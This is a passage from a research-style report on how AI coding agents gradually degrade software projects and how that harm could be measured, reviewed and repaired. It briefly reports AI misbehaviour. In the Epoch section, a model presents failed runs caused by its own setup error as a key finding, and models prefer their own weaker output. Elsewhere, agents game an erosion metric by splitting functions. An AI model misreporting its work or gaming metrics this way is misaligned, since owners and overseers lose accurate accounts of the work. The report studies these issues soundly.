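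Other experiments have had mixed results. In an Anthropic trial summarized in *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), 52 engineers worked with an unfamiliar library, and those who had AI help scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Oertel and colleagues mention a study of 54 students, in which those who built a website with a coding agent remembered and understood less of their code than those who used a chatbot. They also mention an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI.

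Gaps in a team's knowledge of its code could also make later reviews worse. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 articles and forum threads. One common complaint was that AI-written code has no author who can explain its purpose, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose before judging the code. If the reviewer skims instead, the team learns less about the system and knows less at the next review. These are practitioners' opinions, which Agarwal and colleagues present as claims to test.

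Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers had to accept or reject proposed revisions to code. Labeling the author as a person or an AI made no clear difference, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If the same is true in real projects, new mistakes will be harder to catch in code that has already become tangled.

### Incentives that reward speed

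Merging a change brings an immediate benefit, while slow harm comes later and may fall on somebody else. At change 120, the developer of the booking service could have asked the agent to make the phone app use the existing permission check. That might have taken another hour, and it would have made no visible difference until the town's rule about suspended members arrived 51 changes later.

Osmani argues that companies make this worse by measuring how much code people deliver but not how well anyone understands it. The company that He and colleagues studied, for example, had a target for the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A reviewer helps to meet that target by approving without comment, because asking for another round of work delays the merge.

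He and colleagues found little sign that developers manipulated the target. Developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Their output also changed little when the company announced the target, and rose mainly as each developer started using AI and then used it more. But these checks concern the people who write changes and don't show whether the target made reviewers more lenient. The growing workload could explain the approvals without comment equally well.

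METR's maintainers had the opposite incentive, since they were rewarded for good reviews and not for quick merges. They rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted. METR treats this as a sign that reviewers' judgments are noisy, and a project's standards can also change over time. Rewarding careful reviews may also have made the maintainers stricter, but the study had no comparison group with a different incentive. A direct test would give similar teams the same number of changes to review, reward some for merging quickly and others for keeping the code easy to change, and compare what they accept.

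## How can slow harm be measured over months or years?

A test of reviewers' incentives would need a way to score the projects the teams end up with. Session logs, code metrics and revert counts each cover only part of the damage. A project's owner wants to know how much worse off they are overall after a year of agent maintenance than they would have been otherwise.

### Worse off than what?

Cumulative harm is the difference between what a project costs its user over a stated period T when agents maintain it and what it would have cost under a stated alternative:

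H(T) = C_agents(T) − C_alternative(T)

The cost C includes fees, people's time, the losses that faults cause, and the cost of repairing any damage still in the code when the study ends. A study that left out those repairs could miss most of the slow harm, since the copied discount rule costs nothing until the discount changes. Both versions of the project must also receive the same requests, or the one that delivered less would look cheaper.

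Here are some invented figures for one year of the booking service.

| Cost | Current agent | Contractor | Earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and reviewing changes | $20,000 | $60,000 | $22,000 |
| Losses and repairs from faults | $14,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Repairs still needed at the end | $16,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $70,000 | $66,000 |

The agent did $30,000 of damage, against $10,000 for the contractor, but it saves $40,000 a year on making changes. Compared with the contractor, H is therefore −$20,000, and the owner is better off with the agent. Over two years, H would turn positive if the agent's extra damage passed $80,000. A study should therefore report the damage separately from the total, and for more than one period.

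Human work is the natural comparison for an owner who would otherwise hire somebody. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* makes this comparison for single freelance projects. Human evaluators compared an AI's finished work with a paid professional's, and judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good in 15.8% of projects. But people's code decays too, and the result depends on which people the researchers hire. Some owners, such as a small sports club, may have no software at all without an agent.

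Comparing against an earlier agent is cheaper and easier to repeat. It suits an owner deciding whether to upgrade, and in the example the upgrade saves $16,000. It can't show whether agents do slow harm, because H is zero when both agents damage the project equally.

Measuring harm against the user's written requirements doesn't take a second project. The comparison is with an imaginary project that cost the same to build and met every requirement, so H is the whole $30,000 of damage. The weakness of this method is that users often leave out requirements that later prove necessary, as Liu, Liu and colleagues found.

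### Measures from cheap to close

Nobody can observe all of C directly, so researchers measure proxies for it. The proxies closest to what the user wants tend to take the most resources to measure.

| Measure | What it could detect in the booking service | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | The 600-line function and the copied discount | The three permission checks |
| Preserved behavior | A refund that stops working | The suspended treasurer's access, if nobody wrote a test for it |
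| Cost of future changes | The four edits needed to change a discount | Damage in parts that the sample changes don't touch |
| Owner's judgment | Whether any of this matters to the town | Faults that nobody shows the owner |

Code metrics can rank the same code in opposite orders. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' code with the developers' own on problems the models had solved. On Pylint, which scores conventions such as naming and line length, 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the developers. All 20 scored lower on the maintainability index, which draws on deeper properties such as cyclomatic complexity. A team that tracked only Pylint would have concluded that most agents write cleaner code than people. The maintainability index has a drawback too, because it combines several properties into one score. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026)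 avoids a single composite score because code can become wordier without its complexity becoming concentrated in a few functions, or the reverse.

Preserved behavior is closer to what users care about. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, had agents develop seven open-source projects through 98 milestones, which are groups of related commits that together reach one goal. Each milestone gets two scores:

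recall = new tests passed / new tests required

precision = (new tests passed + 1) / (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38%, but scores exceeded 80% when every milestone started from the developers' code. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate over the sequence, but their precision leveled off as broken tests piled up.

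The precision score is harsh, however. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 (0.3%) of the old ones has a precision of 18/35, or 0.51. If it breaks 100 old tests, precision falls to 0.15. A single wrong file name can break a hundred tests at once, so precision may have little to do with how many faults an agent made or how much they matter.

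Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found a different weakness in newer agents. Their 73 tasks each follow one feature through 2 to 10 stages of a real project's history. The agent keeps its code and session throughout, and nobody tells it when a stage has failed. Among features whose new behavior worked, only 3.3% had broken earlier behavior. The larger problem was that agents overlooked their old mistakes. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the error. Part of the difference from SWE-Milestone may come from better models, and part from scoring, since the 3.3% leaves out features whose new behavior didn't work.

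Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of features worked as a whole at the end. A drop this large could happen without decay. If every stage had an independent 62.7% chance of success, a three-stage feature would succeed 25% of the time and a four-stage feature 15%, and the average task has 3.6 stages. Better evidence of decay is that agents implemented the next stage's new behavior 70.2% of the time after a success and 22.6% after a failure. The earlier failure may not explain the whole gap, because a feature that is hard at one stage is probably hard at the next.

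To measure the cost of future changes, researchers have to hold the next task constant, as Pan and colleagues did by running each task from two histories. Chen and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that needs only one history. They scored the code after every round of work and gave later rounds more weight:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here a(cᵢ) is the agent's progress after round i, from 0 at the starting point to 1 when the code passes all the target tests. It is negative if the code passes fewer tests than at the start. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the first agent still averages 0.6, but the second averages (0.4 + 2.4 + 8) / 14 ≈ 0.77.

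Chen and colleagues argue that maintainable code produces more correct results later, so the weighting should reward good design. But it also rewards an agent that starts slowly and catches up. Their regression figures are easier to interpret. Most models broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. Regressions became more frequent over time for 12 of the 20 models, but if each model were equally likely to get better or worse, 12 or more would get worse about a quarter of the time.

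### Grading by the people who would use the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its staff grade models on tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that each task has a rubric listing the items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee. The score is the share of those items that the model's output meets, and at 100% Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the best two models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have sent every one of those tasks back for revision if a person had submitted it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles.

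One failure shows why Epoch wanted people to do the grading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The program had run, so only someone who understood the experiment's purpose would see that the result was worthless.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of results from automatic benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent stand in for the owner.

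Epoch graded separate pieces of work, so its results don't show what happens when one piece builds on another. Few organizations could grade hundreds of merges this carefully, and people may be strict when they grade a machine doing their own jobs. Experts also disagree about severity. When two researchers labeled the same 100 episodes for Tang and colleagues, they agreed in 92% of cases on whether the problem was resolved, but in only 71% on how bad the damage was. A study of slow harm should have at least two graders and ask them concrete questions, such as whether a suspended member can still reach any part of the service.

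### Long histories in short experiments

These benchmarks cover longer histories than a one-task test does, but the agents don't work for months. SWE-CI's tasks span an average of 233 days and 71 commits of the developers' work. The agents get at most 20 rounds to bring the old version up to the new one, and one agent reads the failing tests to decide what to request next. The target version is fixed from the start, so the goal never changes along the way. SWE-Milestone's sequences have 9 to 23 milestones.

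*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes the longest run. Its system, EvoX Genesis, has carried a project through more than a thousand short agent sessions, well beyond the 200 changes in the booking service. Each session starts from work that earlier sessions completed and the system accepted. But these development studies were meant to show that such a system can keep going, and without a second version of the same project, H cannot be calculated.

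A year of real use also includes events that a thousand sessions in a week would not: users find faults, outside libraries change, and the developer forgets why the phone app has its own permission check.

### A protocol with snapshots

A study of real projects could use parts of all this work. Deng and colleagues copy the project after each milestone and test the copy while the agent keeps working. The same method would work with copies made months apart.

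1. Before the first change, the owner writes down the requirements, including ones that nobody would normally put in a request. For the booking service these might be that every part applies the same access rule, and that a new developer can change a price within a day. The owner also records what they would pay for each, since clean code is rarely worth any price.
2. The researchers make two copies of the project. An agent maintains one and the chosen alternative maintains the other. Both get the same requests, in the same words and order.
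3. Every four months, the researchers save a snapshot of each copy with everything needed to run it later, including its libraries and test data.
4. At the end of the year, they give one fixed version of an agent the same ten unseen tasks on every snapshot, each time in a fresh copy. They record whether the new behavior works, whether the old behavior survives, and how much time and money the task took.
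5. Owners grade the snapshots and the results against the original requirements, without knowing who maintained which copy or which month it comes from.

Running all the tasks at the end, in random order, keeps improvements in the test agent from looking like improvements in the code. The tasks should use the program's external interface, because the two copies' internal functions will soon differ. They also need the right difficulty, since the study can't detect a decline if the agent solves all ten on every snapshot. Pan and colleagues had reviewers check that every hidden test followed from a stated requirement. The same check is worth doing here, so that a copy doesn't lose marks for a different but acceptable choice.

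A project gets harder to change as it gains features, no matter who maintains it. The estimate of slow harm is therefore the agent copy's decline on the ten tasks minus the other copy's, a difference-in-differences.

Blind grading will be imperfect because an owner who has used one copy for a year will recognize it. The grader should therefore be someone else who knows the work, such as the manager of another town's community centers. That person may not be able to read code, but can judge whether the right thing happens when a treasurer's membership is suspended.

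Thirty projects would produce 210 snapshots, because the two copies of each project share their first one. Three attempts at each of ten tasks on every snapshot makes 6,300 runs. At the $3.87 per checkpoint that GPT-6 Astra cost in SlopCodeBench, the runs would cost about $24,000, though tasks in larger projects would probably cost more. Paying contractors to maintain 30 copies, at the example's $60,000 a year each, would cost $1.8 million. That expense is probably the main reason studies so far have relied on benchmarks and public records.

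### How many changes a study needs

A less demanding design skips the snapshots and counts faulty changes across many ordinary projects. But slow harm consists of small differences, which are hard to detect this way. If 10% of changes are faulty under the alternative and 11% under the agent, then 200 changes from each would include about 20 and 22 faulty ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

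Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of changes needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For 10% and 11%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 14,700 changes per group.

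That calculation assumes the changes are independent. Changes in the same repository share a developer, a set of tests and a history, so they tend to be good or bad together, and the fiftieth adds less information than the first. With m changes per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of changes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the study needs about 51,000 changes per group.

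| Fault rate rises from 10% to | Changes per group if independent | With 50 per repository, ρ = 0.05 | Repositories per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14,700 | 51,000 | 1,018 |
| 12% | 3,840 | 13,200 | 265 |
| 15% | 680 | 2,360 | 48 |
| 20% | 196 | 680 | 14 |

Collecting more changes from each repository barely reduces the number of repositories needed. With 200 changes each instead of 50, the study of a one-point rise would still need about 808 repositories per group. Maintaining two copies of each project reduces the number much more, because whatever makes a repository unusual affects both copies. If it affected them equally, about 280 repositories would be enough. The copies will become less alike over a year, so a real study would need more than that.

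Somebody also has to decide whether each of those changes is faulty. At ten minutes per change, 102,000 changes would take 17,000 hours.

The snapshot design avoids much of this by measuring the damage after it has added up. If 200 changes raise the failure rate on unseen tasks from 10% to 20%, 29 projects per group would be enough to detect the increase, assuming ten tasks per project and the same correlation. That correlation is a guess, though, and failures on a badly damaged snapshot may well be more strongly correlated.

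### Faults that nobody found

The accuracy of a fault count depends on how well reviewers find faults. A method from ecology can estimate how many they missed. Ecologists mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose two reviewers independently inspect the same snapshot. The first finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 24, or half. If the first finds half of all faults, and found 30, there are 60 in total:

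N = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so about 18 are still undetected. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 42 to 75 for the total number of faults.

The method assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone. If both reviewers had concentrated on those and found 18 of the same faults instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to (30 × 24) / 18 = 40. That would suggest only 4 faults were still unfound, even though the code contains 60 in total.

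Faults that neither reviewer can see are a worse problem because they don't change the estimate. Suppose the snapshot also contains 40 inconsistencies between files, like the three permission checks, and both reviewers miss them because they read one file at a time. The reviewers still find 30 and 24 faults, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100 and they have missed 58. Slow harm is likely to include many faults of this kind, so two copies of the same AI model would be a poor choice of reviewers, as would two people who learned the system from the same colleague. If one reviewer instead looks only for security flaws and the other only for tangled design, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

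As a second check, the researchers plant known faults, called seeded faults, in a copy of the snapshot and count how many the reviewers find among the real ones. Suppose they plant 20 faults that are visible within one file and 20 that are visible only by comparing files. The reviewers find 14 of the first kind and 3 of the second. They also find 42 real faults, of which 39 are within one file and 3 are between files.

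| Kind of fault | Seeded faults found | Real faults found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 14 of 20 (70%) | 39 | 39 / 0.70 = 56 |
| Between files | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 | 3 / 0.15 = 20 |
| All | 17 of 40 | 42 | 76 |

The seeds raise the estimate from 60 to 76 and show where the reviewers are weak. The second row's estimate is very uncertain, since it would be 30 if the reviewers had found two of the seeds instead of three. But even a rough figure serves as a warning, which was not possible with the first method.

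Seeding works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. The safest way to get such faults is to undo old repairs from the project's own history, though this again favors faults that somebody once found. Researchers would have to create faults that involve more than one file themselves, for example by adding a rule to one permission check and leaving it out of another. They should plant faults only in a copy that nobody will deploy.

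### What can go wrong in a year

The agent will probably change during the study. Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so a project's later changes would come from a better agent, which could hide a growing burden from the earlier code. Freezing the agent for a year avoids this problem, but the results then describe a model that few people still use. Most owners would do better to test a policy, such as always using the newest model from one company, and to record which version made each change. Running an old and a new agent on the same snapshots then shows how much of any improvement comes from the agent.

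People and agents will work on the same code even if a study assigns some copies of a codebase to agents and others to human contractors. If a developer spends an evening repairing an agent's permission checks, the agent will look better than it was in a count of faulty lines. The study should compare whole copies by who was assigned to maintain them and include the developer's evening in the time spent on the agent's copy. The contractors may also use AI without saying so. The researchers could forbid it, but they would then be comparing agents with a way of working that is becoming rare.

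Some projects will be abandoned during the study, and leaving them out of the results can hide the worst damage. Suppose agents maintain 20 projects and five owners give up because the code has become impossible to change. The other 15 have an average success rate of 80% on the unseen tasks, the same as 20 projects maintained by people, so comparing only the remaining projects shows no harm. If the five abandoned projects would have scored 40%, the average for all 20 agent-maintained projects is (15 × 80 + 5 × 40) / 20 = 70%. Researchers should keep snapshots of every project from the beginning and run the tasks on the last snapshot before an owner gave up. They should also ask the owner why, because the reason may be unrelated to the code, such as a merger of the sports clubs.

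The owner's requirements will change too. The rule about suspended members did not exist when the agent wrote its first 170 changes, so graders should not mark those changes down for lacking it. But the agent neglected a requirement that did exist, that every part use the same access rule. The owner can add dated amendments to the list of requirements, and graders can score each snapshot against both the original list and that month's version. The written record also helps prevent owners from lowering their expectations to match what they have received. Earlier experiments found that the way people present requirements can change how well a model codes even when the goal stays the same, so *SpecPath* (2026) varies only the history through which an agent learns a specification. In a year-long study, if one copy's maintainer receives a requirement as a clear request and the other's receives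 it as a series of corrections, the results could differ for reasons unrelated to who maintains the code.

A measure can stop working once people or agents aim for it. This happened to erosion when Chapados and colleagues' agents lowered it largely by splitting functions. It could also happen to the ten unseen tasks if they leak or an agent's developers train on them. Researchers could let both groups use any metrics during the year but keep a second set of tasks sealed until the end. If the agent's copy does well on the visible metrics and badly on the sealed tasks, the agent probably learned to improve the score rather than the project.

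## Can better checks or better agents reverse slow harm?

Some people think that if a year-long study finds that an agent has damaged a project, the next generation of agents will undo the damage with almost no effort.

### Two views of borrowing

Refactoring used to take weeks of programmers' time, which few companies would pay for. In the blog post *Agents and Acquiring Debt* (2026), willowbl00 argues that it now seems affordable. A team can also try several designs with little effort and postpone decisions that are hard to reverse until it knows more. This makes it easier to repay the technical debt that Cunningham described teams taking on deliberately, though the post warns that repairs that look easy can disturb code other people are building on. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that requiring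 people to review everything agents write is a dead end.

Strong models write cleaner code than weak ones. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared thirteen current models and found that the better a model was at software tasks, the less its code eroded on SlopCodeBench (r = −0.97). But the thirteen include some weak open models, and erosion hardly improves among the best models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

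The developer Mario Zechner takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026). He argues that human slowness used to limit the damage. A person can only make so many mistakes in a day, and usually stops to clean up when the mess becomes painful. A team of agents has no such limit, so two people using one can reach a level of complexity in weeks that takes a large company years. He doubts that agents can clean up the mess, because they first have to find all the code that needs changing, and they find a smaller share of it as the project grows.

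Zechner calls some of his evidence anecdotal and reports no measurements of search. Yu and colleagues provide some support for him, since the agents they traced saw the relevant security safeguard in only about a third of runs.

### A balance of faults and repairs

Debt grows whenever merges add more of it than repairs remove. Suppose merges add *a* faults a month, and repairs remove a share *q* of the faults already there. The number of faults then levels off at a / q, where

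q = share found × share ordered × share of repairs that work

Suppose a project has 50 merges a month and one in five adds a fault, so a = 10. Each month, checks find 20% of the existing faults, the developer orders repairs for half of those, and 90% of the repairs work. That makes q = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the number of faults levels off at about 111.

| What changes | New faults per month | q | Long-run faults |
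|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.09 | 111 |
| Repairs become 90% cheaper, but nobody orders more | 10 | 0.09 | 111 |
| Repairs become cheaper, and the developer orders all of them | 10 | 0.18 | 56 |
| The same, but merges triple | 30 | 0.18 | 167 |
| Checks find 60% of faults instead of 20% | 10 | 0.27 | 37 |
| Merges halve, and checks find 40% | 5 | 0.18 | 28 |

The price of a repair matters only if it changes how many repairs somebody orders. If no check can find two of the ten new faults each month, the project will have 24 such faults after a year and 48 after two, however cheap repairs become. The booking service's three permission checks would be among them until somebody compared the files.

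### Where debt is cheap

*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025), an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, distinguishes new projects from old systems. A prototype will probably need major revisions anyway, so its technical debt matters relatively little. In an old system, generated code gets tangled up with undocumented dependencies. The article advises that it may be best to avoid AI-generated code entirely when inexperienced developers work on such a system.

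Whether a shortcut is worth taking depends heavily on how long the code will be used. Suppose a shortcut saves two hours now and adds 15 minutes of work a month. It saves time overall in a prototype that the team discards after three months, but becomes a net loss after eight months in a booking service that runs for years. If a later agent can remove the shortcut with the equivalent of half an hour's work, the team still saves time as long as the repair happens within six months. Waiting a year for an agent that can remove it with no work loses an hour, because the shortcut has added three hours of work by then. Harm from a security hole doesn't build up steadily like this, since the hole may cause none for a year and then expose every customer's invoices.

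Anderson and colleagues rely on interviews, press reports and their own economic model, not controlled evidence. One engineer they interviewed complained that AI can't see a company's codebase, but that applies less now that agents search whole projects. The interviews are still useful on who orders repairs. Developers said they often "sneak in" this work during maintenance because managers rarely approve time for it.

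### Tests and static analysis

A project can keep the tests from every earlier task and run them all before each merge. These cumulative regression tests would block many of the inherited test failures that caused most of the loss in SWE-Maintain, but not copied rules, tangled design or flaws that nobody wrote a test for. Pan and colleagues did not compare agents with and without this pre-merge check, and no published trial seems to have done so.

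A static-analysis gate blocks a merge until the agent deals with the analyzer's warnings. Kadam tested this kind of feedback in a controlled experiment on four models, mostly with short programs. Code revised in response to the warnings had 61% to 64% fewer maintainability warnings than code from a single attempt. Kadam also tried a simpler method that used the same number of model calls. The model wrote four versions, and a ranking that drew on the analyzer's warnings picked one. An AI judge rated the revised code below the picked code for all four models, and human raters saw no clear difference. Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with the simpler method on one model. Only one technique clearly beat the simpler method at the technique's own goal, which is about what chance would produce.

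So a gate can remove warnings without making the code better, much as Chapados and colleagues' agents lowered erosion by splitting functions. A gate could catch the conflicting permission checks if somebody wrote a rule for them, such as requiring every file that reads invoices to call the shared check. The willowbl00 post points out that agents make such custom rules practical, but somebody still has to know that the rule is needed. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), says the company relies on many such rules, along with tests, automated reviews and automated refactoring. Cherny says that without them the code can become a mess that is hard to maintain, but he gives no figures.

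### Automated reviewers

AI reviewers are getting better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, reported the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but 64.2% of those they caught only afterwards.

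Slow harm is harder for these reviewers to catch. They did worse on large changes, on less severe bugs and on bugs that require reasoning about distant code. On 800 changes from a company's private code, where they more often needed to know the wider project, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The benchmark also leaves out comments about style, naming and refactoring, so a fourth copy of the discount rule wouldn't count as a bug. *CR-Bench* (2026) likewise found that four review agents missed low-severity defects most often.

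AI reviews may still help people notice small problems. Yang, He and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues. The reviews didn't help them find more of the serious issues or save time.

False alarms are also a problem, because a developer who gets many useless comments will probably ask for fewer repairs. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests and found that 12 of 13 review agents averaged less than 60% useful feedback.

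Some companies already let automated review decide which code changes to merge. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that scores each change for risk and has merged more than 331,000 that qualified. Meta reports faster merges with no loss of production safety. But slow harm consists largely of changes that look low-risk individually, so a system like this would let most of it through.

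### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

A model that doesn't recognize a missing check as a flaw when writing code may not recognize it when reviewing the code either, because its training is the same. It may also search the project the same way and overlook the same files. Starting the review in a fresh session hides the author's reasoning, but it doesn't change the model's training or how it searches.

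Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. When Claude did both reviews, the two reviews shared an average of 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 37% to 46% when Claude did one review and another company's model did the other. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

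GPT-5.4 may have found the extra errors because it is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair. On code, which matters most here, Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session scored higher than any other model. Song also lists serious weaknesses, including an automatic scoring method that nobody checked by hand. The 56.7% figure is the highest from several possible pairings of the runs.

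Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence. In Song's main comparison, Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found

1 − (1 − 0.373) × (1 − 0.427) = 64%

They found 56.7%, so they tended to miss the same errors, perhaps because some were hard for any reviewer. Song cites a study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

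Models vary widely in how well they check their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then reviewed the result for unintended changes in behavior. They caught about 68% of these errors overall, but individual models ranged from one that caught none of its own errors to the model that made the most errors, which caught all of them. In one case, a model correctly explained that dividing two whole numbers gives a different result in Python 3 than in Python 2, but then concluded that the program's behavior was unchanged because the code still used the same division sign.

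Models don't seem to approve their own code out of favoritism. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also preferred Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. After the researchers removed differences in surface style, models showed no significant preference for their own code. However, the experiment asked models to choose between solutions, not to find faults in them.

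### Agents that refactor

Refactoring agents can do most of a large repair if someone tells them exactly what to do. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, which changed about 92 files each on average. The score measures how many of the developers' intended changes an agent made, and is zero if the agent broke too many tests. The best agent, GPT-5.2, scored as follows.

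| What the agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A detailed description of the refactoring | 69.6% |
| Only a general area to improve | 7.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to plan first | 15.1% |
| The same, with a judge who knew the developers' solution choosing among the agent's plans | 20.6% |

The low scores exaggerate the problem, because an agent that chose a different but equally good refactoring would also score badly. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model. But some failures were not a matter of taste, such as when agents fixated on a typo in a class name or added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. In the balance above, these agents would raise the share of repairs that work far more than the share of faults found.

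When agents refactor code in ordinary use, they mostly tidy up. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied 3,907 commits in Java projects in which agents explicitly set out to refactor. The median change in the number of code smells was zero. Removing duplication was the motive for 1.1% of agents' refactorings, compared with 13.7% of people's. An agent told only to clean up the booking service might therefore well leave the four discount rules alone.

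Showing an agent where the problems are leads it to attempt more ambitious changes. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 single-file programs twice, once using its own judgment and once with a tool that reported code smells and a CodeHealth score. The table shows how often the refactored program passed its tests, and how often it both passed and got a better score.

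| Language | Passed, own judgment | Passed, with tool | Passed and improved, own judgment | Passed and improved, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

The tool led the agent to split up long functions instead of renaming variables. It also used three to five times as many tokens and created new problems. In Java, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

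The result also depended on how bad the code already was. Below a CodeHealth score of 4.9 for C++, 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python, the agent was less likely to succeed with the tool than without it, because large restructurings of bad code more often broke something. This is a reason not to let code decay while waiting for a better agent. However, the experiment used a small open model that couldn't see the tests, and a project with good tests could reject most of the broken versions. The experiment also used the same tool to guide the agent and to grade its code, and one of the three researchers works for CodeScene, which makes the tool.

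None of these experiments tested scheduled refactoring. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI cleaned up its code every Friday for a time, but had no comparison group. A proper trial would run the same project for months with and without regular cleanups, and nobody seems to have done one.

### Repository instruction files

Many projects contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, that agents read at the start of every session. Developers can use it to record that every part of the booking service must use the same permission check. It can also hold requests for clean or secure code, so developers don't have to repeat them. In earlier experiments, such requests improved results but did not stop the decay or the copying of flaws. The file cannot detect mistakes, and as Zechner points out, somebody has to notice an agent's mistake before writing a rule against it.

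*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) compared agents' success with and without such files on standard benchmark tasks and on issues from projects whose developers had written their own files. The files did not generally improve success, and they raised costs by more than 20% on average. But agents followed the instructions, and Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices. A rule about permission checks is one such practice. The experiment measured whether agents completed single tasks, so it can't show whether the files keep a project maintainable. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) adds that the experiment doesn't show which kinds of instruction help or hurt.

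A wrong or outdated instruction can spread a mistake through every later change. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review. One file told agents to build the software with a version of the Go language that didn't exist yet. The researchers also gave three AI reviewers the full projects, and the reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,962 concerns from earlier reviews. This score doesn't count any valid new points the AI reviewers made, but the concerns they missed included whether an instruction was true, current or needed at all.

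### Limits on volume

Zechner proposes that agents generate no more code each day than people can review. This limit reduces the number of faults added and gives reviewers time to find more of them. In the table of faults and repairs, halving the merges and doubling the share of faults found together cut the long-run total from 111 to 28. The limit works only on faults that a careful reader could see in the diff, which excludes the booking service's separate permission checks.

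No controlled evidence supports such limits. The closest evidence comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviews became thinner as each reviewer's load doubled, but nobody there tested what happens when the load falls again. A limit would also delay useful features, though possibly fewer than one might expect, because in Demirer and colleagues' study a 180% increase in commits came with only 30% more releases.

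### Training for maintainable code

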